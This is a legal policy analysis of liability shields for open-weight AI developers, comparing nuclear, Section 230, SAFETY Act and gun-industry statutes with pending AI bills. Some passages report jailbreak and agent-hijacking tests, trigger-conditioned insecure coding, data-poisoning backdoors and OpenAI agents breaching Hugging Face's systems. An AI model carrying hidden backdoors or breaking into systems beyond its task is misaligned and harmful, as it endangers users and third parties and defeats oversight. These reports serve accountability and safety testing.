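### Whether victims must get something in return

When states introduced workers' compensation, workers gave up the right to sue their employers for negligence in exchange for payment without having to prove fault. The Supreme Court accepted that exchange in 1917 but left open whether a state could take away the right and give nothing in return. People who lived near planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina later objected that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which then capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, limited their right to damages and gave them nothing in return.

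The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It doubted that the Constitution requires a substitute for a lost common-law claim, but did not decide the point because it found that the act provided a reasonable one. The act assured victims of a fund and required companies to give up their usual defences after a serious accident, so victims would not need to prove negligence. Congress had also promised to take whatever further action was needed if the damage exceeded the cap.

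This objection looks weak as a constitutional argument against an AI shield. The gun-makers' law provides no fund, and in *Gustafson* the trial court rejected the parents' claim that it denied them due process. However, Pennsylvania's highest court did not take up that question, and the US Supreme Court has never said that Congress may abolish a remedy for death or injury and put nothing in its place. The objection has more force as an argument about fairness. Sauer and colleagues point out that the gun-makers' law lets victims sue the person who fired the gun. The twenty families would keep the equivalent right to sue whoever ran the model, but that right is worth nothing if no one can find that person or if he has no money.

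### Four statutes compared

Congress has limited liability for other industries in very different ways.

| Statute | Trigger | What it takes away | Main exceptions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | A nuclear accident at a covered facility | Liability above a ceiling, now roughly $16 billion for a large reactor | Acts of war; workers' compensation claims | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and requires insurance |
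| Section 230 (1996) | A claim that treats an online service as the publisher of someone else's content | The whole claim | Federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy, some sex-trafficking claims | No one in advance; a judge after a suit |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | An act of terrorism involving an approved anti-terrorism technology | Punitive damages, and liability above the required insurance | Fraud or wilful misconduct in the application defeats the strongest protection | The Department of Homeland Security, in advance |
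| Gun-makers' law (2005) | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | Damages, court orders, fines and penalties | Six, including knowing violations of gun-sale statutes | No one checks the product's safety; a judge applies the law after a suit |

#### Price-Anderson and the SAFETY Act

The Price-Anderson Act works because nuclear operators are few, large and licensed. Each carries about $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a major accident anywhere in the country, every operator pays into a common pool, up to about $160 million per reactor. The money covers anyone found liable, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. This would suit open-weight models, where the fault might lie with the developer, a modifier, a host or an application maker. The largest AI companies could afford to pay into a pool, but a university or small research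 institute could not, and neither needs a license to publish weights. It would also be harder to trace the harm to its source, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, whereas they can easily identify the reactor in a nuclear accident.

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from selling anti-terrorism products. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which can grant protection at two levels. "Designation" limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. "Certification" follows a fuller review of whether the product works and is safe, and adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence. A plaintiff can defeat that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deceived the department through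 fraud or wilful misconduct.

A general-purpose model would not qualify, since the product must have a specific anti-terrorism purpose, but the procedure could still serve as a template. Model weights are a fixed set of files, so an agency could test one exact version and protect only that version. Under the department's rules, a designation ends automatically if the product changes significantly. That makes sense for a scanner that only its manufacturer redesigns, but thousands of other people may alter an open-weight model in the first month after its release. Congress would have to decide whether the original developer keeps its protection when someone else's altered copy causes harm, the case in which the developer would most want protection.

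It has also been unclear what triggers the SAFETY Act's protection. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts claimed protection because its security contractor had SAFETY Act certification. The Secretary of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and lawyers disputed whether a declaration was necessary. MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court decided the question.

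#### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A website can therefore escape liability for a user's defamatory post even if it knew about the post and left it up. It loses this protection for content it helped to create.

That exception is the main obstacle for AI companies, because a model composes its answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI output might fall outside the law for this reason, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. A company can reply that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data. That argument may work when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website, but it is much less convincing when the chatbot produces instructions that no one had written before.

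Section 230 is also harder for an open-weight developer to invoke, because it protects services that give many users access to a server, along with some related software, and a model can run on a laptop without a server. A repository such as Hugging Face has a better argument, since it stores files that other people made, though it is uncertain whether a court would treat a harmful set of weights like a harmful post. Proskauer notes that a pending Senate bill would repeal Section 230, while the White House wants a shield with a similar purpose for AI developers.

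#### The gun-makers' law

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) is the closest precedent, because it protects the gun industry from suits over other people's misuse of its products. It bars those suits from federal and state courts, and it required judges to immediately dismiss any already pending. Cities had been suing the industry for years, including Chicago, which sued 22 manufacturers in 1998 over the costs of gun violence to its police and hospitals. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of the bill replied that only 57 of about 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. The Service also cites a 2024 study by Mark Gius, which found that the law increased the supply of handguns but had little effect on rifles and other long guns. Supporters of liability protection for AI developers hope it would similarly increase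 the supply of open models.

The protection broadly covers suits over "criminal or unlawful misuse" and does not require a conviction. In *Gustafson*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a 14-year-old's act qualified as such misuse even though he believed the gun was unloaded. The barred suits include administrative proceedings and actions for fines and penalties, as well as actions for damages. An AI statute with the same definition would protect developers from state officials as well as from the twenty families.

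An exception for defective products did not help J.R. Gustafson's parents, because it does not apply when a deliberate act that is also a crime made the gun fire. The law treats that act as the only legal cause of the harm. In an AI statute, the same rule would defeat the argument that a careful developer would have built safeguards that were harder to remove, at least when a criminal had removed them. The teenager whom an untested model encourages to self-harm could probably still sue, because no one misused the model unlawfully. Congress considered a more generous exception for gun victims, covering gross negligence or recklessness, but left it out of the final law. Such an exception would have given the twenty families a good chance, because the developer knew its test results.

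Most litigation has concerned the "predicate exception", which allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation caused the harm. Federal appeals courts in New York and California held that general nuisance laws don't count as such statutes, while an Indiana court held that they can. Connecticut's highest court accepted a general unfair trade practices law in a suit over the Sandy Hook school shooting, and the families later settled for $73 million.

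Mexico tried to use the exception by arguing that American gun-makers had aided and abetted illegal sales to drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed guns that appealed to cartels. The Court considered the alleged conduct indifference rather than assistance. A company that sells to everyone on the same terms does not become an accomplice just because it knows that some customers will commit crimes, and failing to prevent those crimes is rarely enough to make it one. The Court contrasted the gun-makers with a mail-order pharmacy that had sold one small-town doctor huge quantities of morphine, offered him special discounts and ignored official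 warnings.

An open-weight developer posts the same files for everyone, so it would almost never lose a shield under an aiding-and-abetting exception. The comparison with guns is less favourable to developers in another respect, because Congress left other controls on the gun industry in place when it took away the lawsuits. Gun-makers and dealers need federal licences, and a licensed dealer must generally run a background check before a sale. The Court noted in Mexico's case that the industry was already highly regulated. Someone who downloads weights faces no comparable check. Police can also use serial numbers to trace guns, whereas a modified model may carry nothing that reliably identifies its developer.

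The exception has also let states restore some of the liability that Congress removed. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) describes a 2021 New York law that lets officials and individuals sue gun companies that lack "reasonable controls and procedures" against illegal use. The industry argued that federal law preempted the law but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026. The refusal sets no precedent, but Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026) takes it as a sign that states still have room to legislate. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rejects gunmakers' challenge to New York liability law* (2026) lists nine other states with such laws and adds that Virginia joined them in 2026.

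An AI shield with the same exception would encourage states to pass statutes on the release of model weights, and injured people could sue developers who violated them. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to violations of federal statutes. A developer would then lose its protection only for violating federal law, which has almost no rules about releasing weights.

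## The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, is a bill in the US House of Representatives to promote American open-weight models. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. Its official title and its sponsor's summary describe only promotion and research by the Commerce Department, and neither mentions a liability shield. If the bill became law, the twenty families in the previous section's example could apparently still sue the developer.

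### What the Commerce Department would do

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to "support the adoption and use of American open artificial ..." (Congressional Record, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the Commerce Department would identify and address barriers to using American models, coordinate with American companies, including startups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad (*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

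If the department finds that fear of lawsuits is one of those barriers, it could ask Congress for a liability shield, but it could not create one itself. It might also find that other barriers matter more, such as the fear of distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. A liability shield would not address that fear, which the Manhattan Institute thinks is part of why leading American companies keep even their older models closed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable.

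The bill would also require Commerce to assess the risks that models from foreign adversaries pose to Americans' personal and proprietary information and to supply chains. Commerce would also examine the models' accuracy, censorship and safeguards against misuse, and whether they create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open ones. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Commerce would have to announce the risks regularly.

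The Commerce Department already does some of this work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran the jailbreak tests that DeepSeek did badly on. According to the Manhattan Institute, the center's 2025 study also found that agents built on DeepSeek were on average twelve times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

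GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so that hijacking result is of limited use to a buyer who wants to run a model on its own servers. Evans' bill would make the comparison with American open models, but his office lists only adoption, cost, capabilities and performance as things to compare. The department could therefore publish a Chinese model's security weaknesses without saying whether an American open model has the same ones.

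Some of the risks on the list are hard to test for because testers find them only if they think to include the right trigger in a prompt. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a topic such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

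Deliberate sabotage would be harder still to detect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a hidden backdoor in a language model. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American alternatives to Chinese models, acknowledges there is no public evidence that any Chinese model contains a state-planted backdoor. The Commerce Department could report the backdoor triggers testers find, but it could not guarantee that a model has no others.

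The risk to personal information depends on where the model runs, so a useful report would have to assess downloaded copies and the Chinese developers' own apps separately.

Adoption is also difficult to measure. On Hugging Face, Chinese models had 41 percent of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models had 36.5 percent. On OpenRouter, Chinese companies' models handled more than 45 percent of the weekly text by April. Global Times cites figures from Vercel's service that put open-weight models from all countries at 54 percent on one day in late August and 62 percent on another. None of these counts include private use after download, so Commerce would have to ask companies directly, as congressional investigators did with DoorDash.

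### Which models would qualify

The bill promotes "qualified open models", which according to Evans' office are models "developed and made available by U.S. persons". The term excludes models developed or made available by a "covered nation" or an entity it controls. The office's summary does not list the covered nations, but a federal defence procurement statute uses the same term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

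OpenAI's gpt-oss and the research institute Ai2's models would presumably qualify. A model developed in France by Mistral would not, because Mistral is not American. It would not be a foreign adversary's model either, so the department would have no evident duty to promote or investigate it.

The definition is hardest to apply when an American company retrains a Chinese model and publishes the result, because a Chinese company did much of the training. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. If such models qualify, Commerce could end up promoting one that has inherited the censorship or insecure coding the department is supposed to expose. If they do not, the government would exclude some of the most capable models that American companies publish. Commerce would also need to decide how much retraining makes a model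 American.

Conversely, if a Chinese company compressed gpt-oss to run on cheaper hardware and uploaded its own copy, OpenAI's original would qualify but the copy probably would not, even if the two behaved almost identically.

It is also unclear how open a model must be. The bill aims to promote American alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek, which suggests that publishing the weights would be enough, even without the "data recipe" that a strict definition of open-source AI requires.

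Evans' summary does not make qualification depend on safety tests, a particular licence or the size of the model. It also mentions no declaration by the developer, so a developer would have no certificate to falsify. Lying to the department about a model's origin could still be a crime under the general federal law against false statements, but the developer would have no liability shield to lose.

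### Whether the bill limits liability

Evans' office says the Act would support American open-source AI, connect the government with American companies, expose risks from foreign adversaries' models, and increase transparency about those models. It does not list protection from lawsuits or fines. A sponsor seeking the industry's support would probably mention such protection, since it is the benefit developers would value most.

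The bill's committee referral also suggests that it contains no liability protection. The House sends a bill to every committee with authority over its subject, and the Judiciary Committee is responsible for civil court proceedings. On the day Evans introduced his bill, a bill to limit the enforcement of foreign censorship judgments went to Judiciary, but his went only to Energy and Commerce. This is modest evidence, because Energy and Commerce also handles product-safety laws, which can contain preemption clauses that block lawsuits.

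The bill very probably contains no liability shield for developers. A press release can omit a short clause, and the customary "and for other purposes" in the long title could cover almost anything, but a clause that stopped bereaved families from suing would probably be the most disputed part of the bill. Govly's *CMT Subcommittee Markup* (2026), a summary for government contractors, mentions amendments on semiconductor equipment and ticket sales but none on developers' liability. These accounts give no sign that anyone proposed a shield or removed one.

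### What it could change in court

Even without a liability clause, a developer could cite the Act in a lawsuit to argue that Congress wants people to use American open models and that courts should not penalise companies for publishing them. A judge deciding whether policy reasons rule out a duty of care might give this argument some weight, as might a jury comparing the benefits of a release with its risks.

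It would be a weak argument for preemption, however. The Supreme Court allowed punitive damages in *Silkwood* even though federal law had long encouraged the nuclear industry. A policy of promoting American models would be even less likely to block the twenty families' claim, because it would set no federal safety standard for those models.

The department's findings could increase the legal risk for American companies that use Chinese models. Suppose Commerce reports that one of these models often writes insecure code, and a company then uses it to write hospital software without checking the code. An attacker exploits a flaw in the software, the hospital's systems fail and patients are injured. The patients' lawyers would cite the federal report as evidence that the company could have foreseen the danger.

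A company that chose a qualified American model instead would get little help from that label in court, because the definition covers who made the model and who released it, not whether the model is safe.

For the same reason, the definition would be a poor basis for a future liability shield. If Congress barred suits against developers of all qualified open models, it would protect an American developer in the twenty families' case despite its alarming test results. Chinese developers would have no protection, though they are often harder to sue. Congress would need to add conditions about testing and safeguards, and someone would have to check that developers met them.

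### Support and objections

Evans presents the bill as part of a race with China. "We should be making it easier for our nation's innovators and startups to build", he said in his office's announcement, adding that the bill includes "common sense consumer protections". According to his office, those protections consist mainly of public information about foreign models. Someone injured by a model would get no new right to sue and no compensation.

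Congress also heard a case for promoting American models before Evans introduced the bill. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, testified at a subcommittee hearing on 30 June. In his written testimony, Chilson (2026) cites the draft Act and two June articles on the progress of Chinese AI, one titled *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026), subcommittee chairman Gus Bilirakis linked leadership in AI and other new technologies to national security and economic strength.

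That summer, the industry worried mainly about government restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, compares open weights with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is used by the American military. According to Global Times, two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed the letter, which urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Evans' bill fits the letter's aims but does not settle who pays when someone is hurt.

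Global Times accuses the bill of "double standards" because it promotes American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese companies, and its article also praises China's approach to AI as open and inclusive. But the complaint is partly fair, because people can also try to remove an American open model's safeguards by retraining it, and the department's risk reports would apparently leave American models out.

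Evans could reply that Chinese companies present an additional danger. Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence work, and outsiders cannot verify how they trained their models. That justifies extra scrutiny of Chinese models, such as checks for hidden backdoors. It is a weaker reason to leave American models out of tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, since an attacker could use a model from either country.

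Some members raised concerns about regulatory authority and privacy during debates on AI leadership and children's online safety at the subcommittee's September session, according to Govly. The session covered twelve bills, and Govly's summary does not link these concerns specifically to Evans' bill.

### Progress through Congress

The Act began as an unnumbered draft. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) lists it among ten measures before the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade on 30 June. The witnesses included Chilson and representatives of the US Chamber of Commerce, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the Federation of American Scientists.

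Evans formally introduced the bill on 27 August without cosponsors, citing Congress's power to regulate commerce as its constitutional basis. That power could support a liability shield, but members must cite a constitutional basis for every bill, so the citation is not evidence for or against a shield in this one.

The subcommittee took up the bill five days later at a markup, a session in which members debate, amend and vote on legislation. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it with bills on memory chips, recycling claims and ticket bots. Dress and Whitford (2026), in *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*, reported that the bills on AI and supply chains advanced that day. Govly says several of the twelve bills advanced by voice vote, which leaves no record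 of how each member voted, but does not identify them.

Some accounts overstate the approval's importance. Global Times wrote that "the US Congress" had advanced the Act, when only a subcommittee had. The full House Energy and Commerce Committee met the next day for a separate markup, which its *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026) describes as covering ten bills on red tape, household costs and nuclear energy.

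After the subcommittee vote, the bill would normally still have to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate, then go to the president. Congressional leaders can shorten this process by adding a small bill to a larger one that is likely to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A bill that mainly gives a department research and promotion duties is easier to add than one that takes away people's right to sue.

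As of early December 2026, about four weeks remain before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any House or Senate bill that has not become law by then lapses. A member of the next Congress could reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number and need new committee votes, because the subcommittee's approval would not carry over. Reintroduction would also be an opportunity to add a liability clause.

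### Other federal protection for open models

The White House has its own voluntary framework for cooperating with AI developers on advanced models before release, but it has not published the text. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework contains an express statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. This statement explicitly protects open models, but only from that reading of the framework. It does not stop an injured person from suing or limit what other laws require.

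Even that protection may change. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the framework did not yet include open models but that officials could add them later. The government might then ask developers to cooperate before publishing weights. In a negligence suit, a plaintiff could ask why a developer had declined an evaluation that its competitors accepted.

Under the Manhattan Institute's proposed antitrust safe harbour, each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before its developer published the weights. Evans' bill appears to lack this condition. Passing the evaluation would not protect a company from a suit by injured people, but it would be useful evidence that the company had taken care.

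The Trump administration has considered using liability to restrain Chinese models. According to Axios, it discussed an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Hosts such as cloud companies would have borne that liability, not the Chinese developers. A customer who ran the same weights on its own servers would have had no host to hold responsible.

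## Federal proposals for AI developers in general: shields and new liabilities

Developers of open-weight models could gain protection from a law written for all AI developers, even if Congress never passes a bill specifically on open-weight models. In March 2026, the White House proposed shielding AI developers from penalties for other people's unlawful acts. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would shield developers from suits over mistakes AI makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using it. Members of both parties have also drafted bills that would make developers easier to sue, and these could apply to open-weight developers unless Congress exempted them.

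### The White House's third-party clause

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026) makes recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. It recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework does not mention open weights or define the terms in this recommendation. Those terms are fairly easy to apply to a chatbot on a company's own servers but much harder to apply to a model that strangers have retrained.

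"Penalize" could refer only to fines, in which case the twenty families from the earlier example could still sue for damages. It would then be unclear whether the clause covers punitive damages, which punish the defendant but usually go to the plaintiff. Congress avoided this problem in the gun-makers' law by listing damages, fines and penalties separately. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) reads the clause more broadly, as a bar on holding developers liable. On either reading, the clause restricts only the states, so Congress could still create a federal claim against developers.

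The term "third party" is hard to apply when several parties modify or use the same model. Suppose company A publishes a model, company B removes its safeguards and republishes it under a new name, and a criminal uses B's version to shut down a hospital's computers. B and the criminal are both third parties to A. But because B also trains and publishes models, it would probably count as an AI developer and escape penalties for the criminal's conduct. Congress could prevent that by withholding protection from anyone who deliberately weakens a model's safeguards.

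Company A might have the opposite problem. The clause covers conduct involving developers' own models, and B's version may no longer be A's model. Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, could plausibly count as either company's model. If the clause stopped covering developers once someone else substantially changed their models, it would not protect open-weight developers in the cases that worry them most, and they would have to rely on existing legal defences. A host that only runs the model may not be a developer. States could still penalise the host, which would give officials a reason to pursue hosts when they can't reach the developer.

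Some harms involve no third party. If an untested model encourages a teenager to harm himself, he is both user and victim and has done nothing unlawful, so the clause would not block a suit by his parents.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also cause harm that nobody intended. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The clause would not have helped OpenAI, because the agents were its own and software is not a legal person. It is less clear whether the clause would protect the developer of an open-weight model if a small firm downloads the model and sets it to work on a legitimate task, and the model breaks into another company's systems. Hacking offences usually require intent, so a firm that did not intend the break-in may have done nothing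 unlawful, in which case the clause would not protect the developer.

"Unlawful" plainly covers crimes, but it may not cover carelessness. If a university retrains a model badly and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, the university may have committed a civil wrong, but few lawyers would call the mistake unlawful conduct. On this reading, the developer would be protected if a user committed murder but not if a user made an honest error. The distinction has some basis in existing law, since courts have long been more willing to excuse a defendant when someone else's deliberate crime caused the harm. Even so, this reading would disappoint developers whose main customers are businesses.

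Congress would also have to decide what counts as proof that the conduct was unlawful. The gun-makers' law does not require a conviction. An AI shield that required one would be of little use to open-weight developers, because an attacker who used a downloaded model may never be identified, let alone convicted.

### Poor design or someone else's crime

Many plaintiffs suing developers allege both that the model was badly designed and that a user misused it. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only the developer, did not identify the users, and claimed defective design and negligence, among other things. Under the White House clause, xAI could argue that the users were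 responsible for any wrongdoing, and she could answer that a properly designed chatbot would have refused their requests. Both arguments could be right, and the clause gives a court no way to choose between them.

Tran thinks narrow design rules would probably survive, such as California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols. An operator without protocols breaks that law whatever its users do. Laws that require constant monitoring, or safeguards that change as people's use changes, are more open to challenge, because a developer can argue that the state is really punishing it for its users' behaviour. Tran expects the effect to appear in state legislatures before it appears in courts, as legislators write narrower laws to prevent this argument.

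Tran also thinks courts can probably handle many of these disputes under existing rules on design defects and foreseeable misuse, and cites *Garcia* as a case that a court cleanly resolved on design-defect grounds. That overstates the ruling, which only let the claims go ahead.

An open-weight developer can't monitor its users, so the state rules that matter most to it concern testing and safeguards before release. Suppose a state required safeguards that could withstand cheap retraining. If officials tested a model and fined the developer because the safeguards failed, no third party would be involved. If they fined the developer only after a criminal had removed the safeguards, it could invoke the clause, even though the safeguards would be equally weak in both cases. The framework's separate recommendation that states should not regulate AI development might defeat the law either way.

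The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws on fraud and consumer protection. Negligence law applies to nearly everyone, so the twenty families could rely on this exception while the developer relied on the third-party clause. The framework does not specify which provision takes priority. Courts often let a specific provision override a general one, which would favour the developer, but Congress could add a sentence to the law specifying which one prevails.

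The White House defends its limits on states by arguing that AI development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security, and that the country needs one standard instead of fifty. These arguments support a national rule but do not show that it should favour developers, since Congress could equally adopt a national standard that made them liable for foreseeable misuse.

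According to Tran, a new federal shield would also benefit AI companies by sparing them from finding out whether Section 230 covers their models' output. They have been reluctant to test this. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, brought after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking Section 230.

### The RISE Act's exchange of immunity for disclosure

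Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. The bill would give a developer immunity from civil liability for its product's "errors" when a learned professional uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone with a licence or similar authorisation, a duty of care to clients, and independent judgement about the tools they use. Typical cases would be a doctor asking a model to interpret a patient's symptoms or a lawyer asking one to find precedents.

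According to the bill's findings, unclear liability is slowing the use of AI in medicine, law and finance, and professionals can't judge a tool whose developer tells them little about it. Lummis therefore proposes that the developer explain what the product can and can't do and that, in exchange, the professional take responsibility for relying on it. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* quotes her description of the bill as a safe harbour for developers "only if they meet clear standards for transparency and documentation". It adds that the bill's drafters consulted the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

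To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both available. The model card describes the training data sources, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. It must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's request), any written principles used in training, and the guidance given to people who rated the model's answers.

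The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety and the developer gives a written reason for each removal. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails, and the areas it is suitable for.

The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. Missing this deadline ends the immunity only if the failure to update causes harm after the deadline. For example, a developer might learn on 1 March that its model confuses two drugs with similar names, and not update its documents by 31 March. If a doctor relies on the old documents and poisons a patient on 10 April, the developer loses its immunity. The developer would not lose immunity under this rule if the poisoning happened on 20 March, or if the missing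 update did not cause the April injury.

The immunity also excludes recklessness, wilful misconduct, and claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, but it covers ordinary carelessness. The bill defines many errors in terms of harm that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, so a patient could prove that the developer should have caught the problem and still lose. The patient could sue the doctor, whose malpractice insurer would probably pay. A supporter of the bill could argue that liability belongs with the doctor, who chose the tool and examined the patient. But a doctor who followed the documentation carefully may have done nothing wrong, and the patient would then get nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

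The RISE Act would cover few uses of open-weight models, because common business uses such as customer assistance and coding do not normally involve a licensed professional serving a client. It would not protect the developer in the twenty families' case either. The killer was not a professional at work, and accurate instructions for making a pathogen are not an "error" under the bill. Publishing the weights despite alarming test results might also be reckless.

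The bill does not define "artificial intelligence product", so it is unclear what a developer must document when someone else modifies its model. If a university retrains an open-weight model to diagnose rare diseases and a hospital doctor uses the result, both the original company and the university could seek immunity, because the bill counts anyone who creates, modifies or markets an AI product as a developer. If the product is the university's diagnostic tool, the original company would need a model card for something it may never have seen. If the product is the original model, the company's documents might satisfy the bill, but the doctor would learn nothing from them about the university's changes.

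The university would have a different problem. Its model card must describe the sources of the training data, but the original developer did most of the training and probably has not published a full account of its data. The university could describe the data it added and repeat what the developer disclosed, but a court might not accept that as a complete card.

The update rule is also somewhat too lenient toward open-weight developers. One of its two triggers is the developer's discovery of a problem, and a company that can't see how doctors use its model will discover fewer problems than one that runs the model on its own servers. The Act would not require open-weight developers to look for problems after release. Congress could correct this by requiring developers to offer hospitals and other users a way to report errors.

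The bill would most clearly benefit a developer whose unmodified model a clinic or law firm runs on its own computers. Such uses are a small part of the dispute over open weights. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and the bill's proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

### Making AI a product under federal law

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would move the law in the other direction. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), is "to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products". The word "products" matters because courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

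Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes a very broad definition that covers any software, data system, application, tool or utility that uses machine learning or similar methods to make or assist predictions or decisions. Model weights would probably qualify. As Mondaq describes it, the definition does not require a sale, so a research institute that gives a model away might face the same liability as a company that profits from one. Currently, the institute has a good argument that product liability law does not apply to it.

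The AI LEAD Act would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Some of these require proof of fault or something close to it. A design claim, for instance, generally requires showing that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. The strict liability claim does not require proof of carelessness, but the defect must have existed when the developer deployed the product, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Injured people (individually or as a class), state attorneys general, and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue in federal court.

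Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model statute by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. The bill's findings present a federal standard as a way to remove barriers to interstate commerce while protecting individuals' rights. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Mondaq objects that this is unfair because a company could owe damages under rules that did not exist when it released its model. This would affect open-weight developers more than others, because they can't withdraw the models they have already released.

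Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft with a similar liability scheme on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework. People call it the Trump America AI Act. The official title of the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* is even longer than that, and the draft runs to nearly 300 pages. One part, Title VII, has almost the same purpose as the AI LEAD Act and the same section headings on developers' and deployers' liability. (A deployer is, roughly, a business that puts an AI system to use.)

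Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims under the Blackburn draft. Covered harms would include financial loss and reputational damage as well as physical injury. This would help the American bank in the earlier example, because negligence law might not cover its purely financial loss. The bank would still have to connect that loss to a fault in the model.

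The Blackburn draft would also help the twenty families. Under existing law they would struggle to name a safer design, but the draft would excuse them from proving a reasonable alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". They could argue that a model that guides amateurs through making a pathogen meets that description, and the developer's own test results would support them. The developer would reply that its model is a general tool with millions of harmless uses. A court might well agree with the developer, because the families' real complaint is about the decision to publish the model rather than its design.

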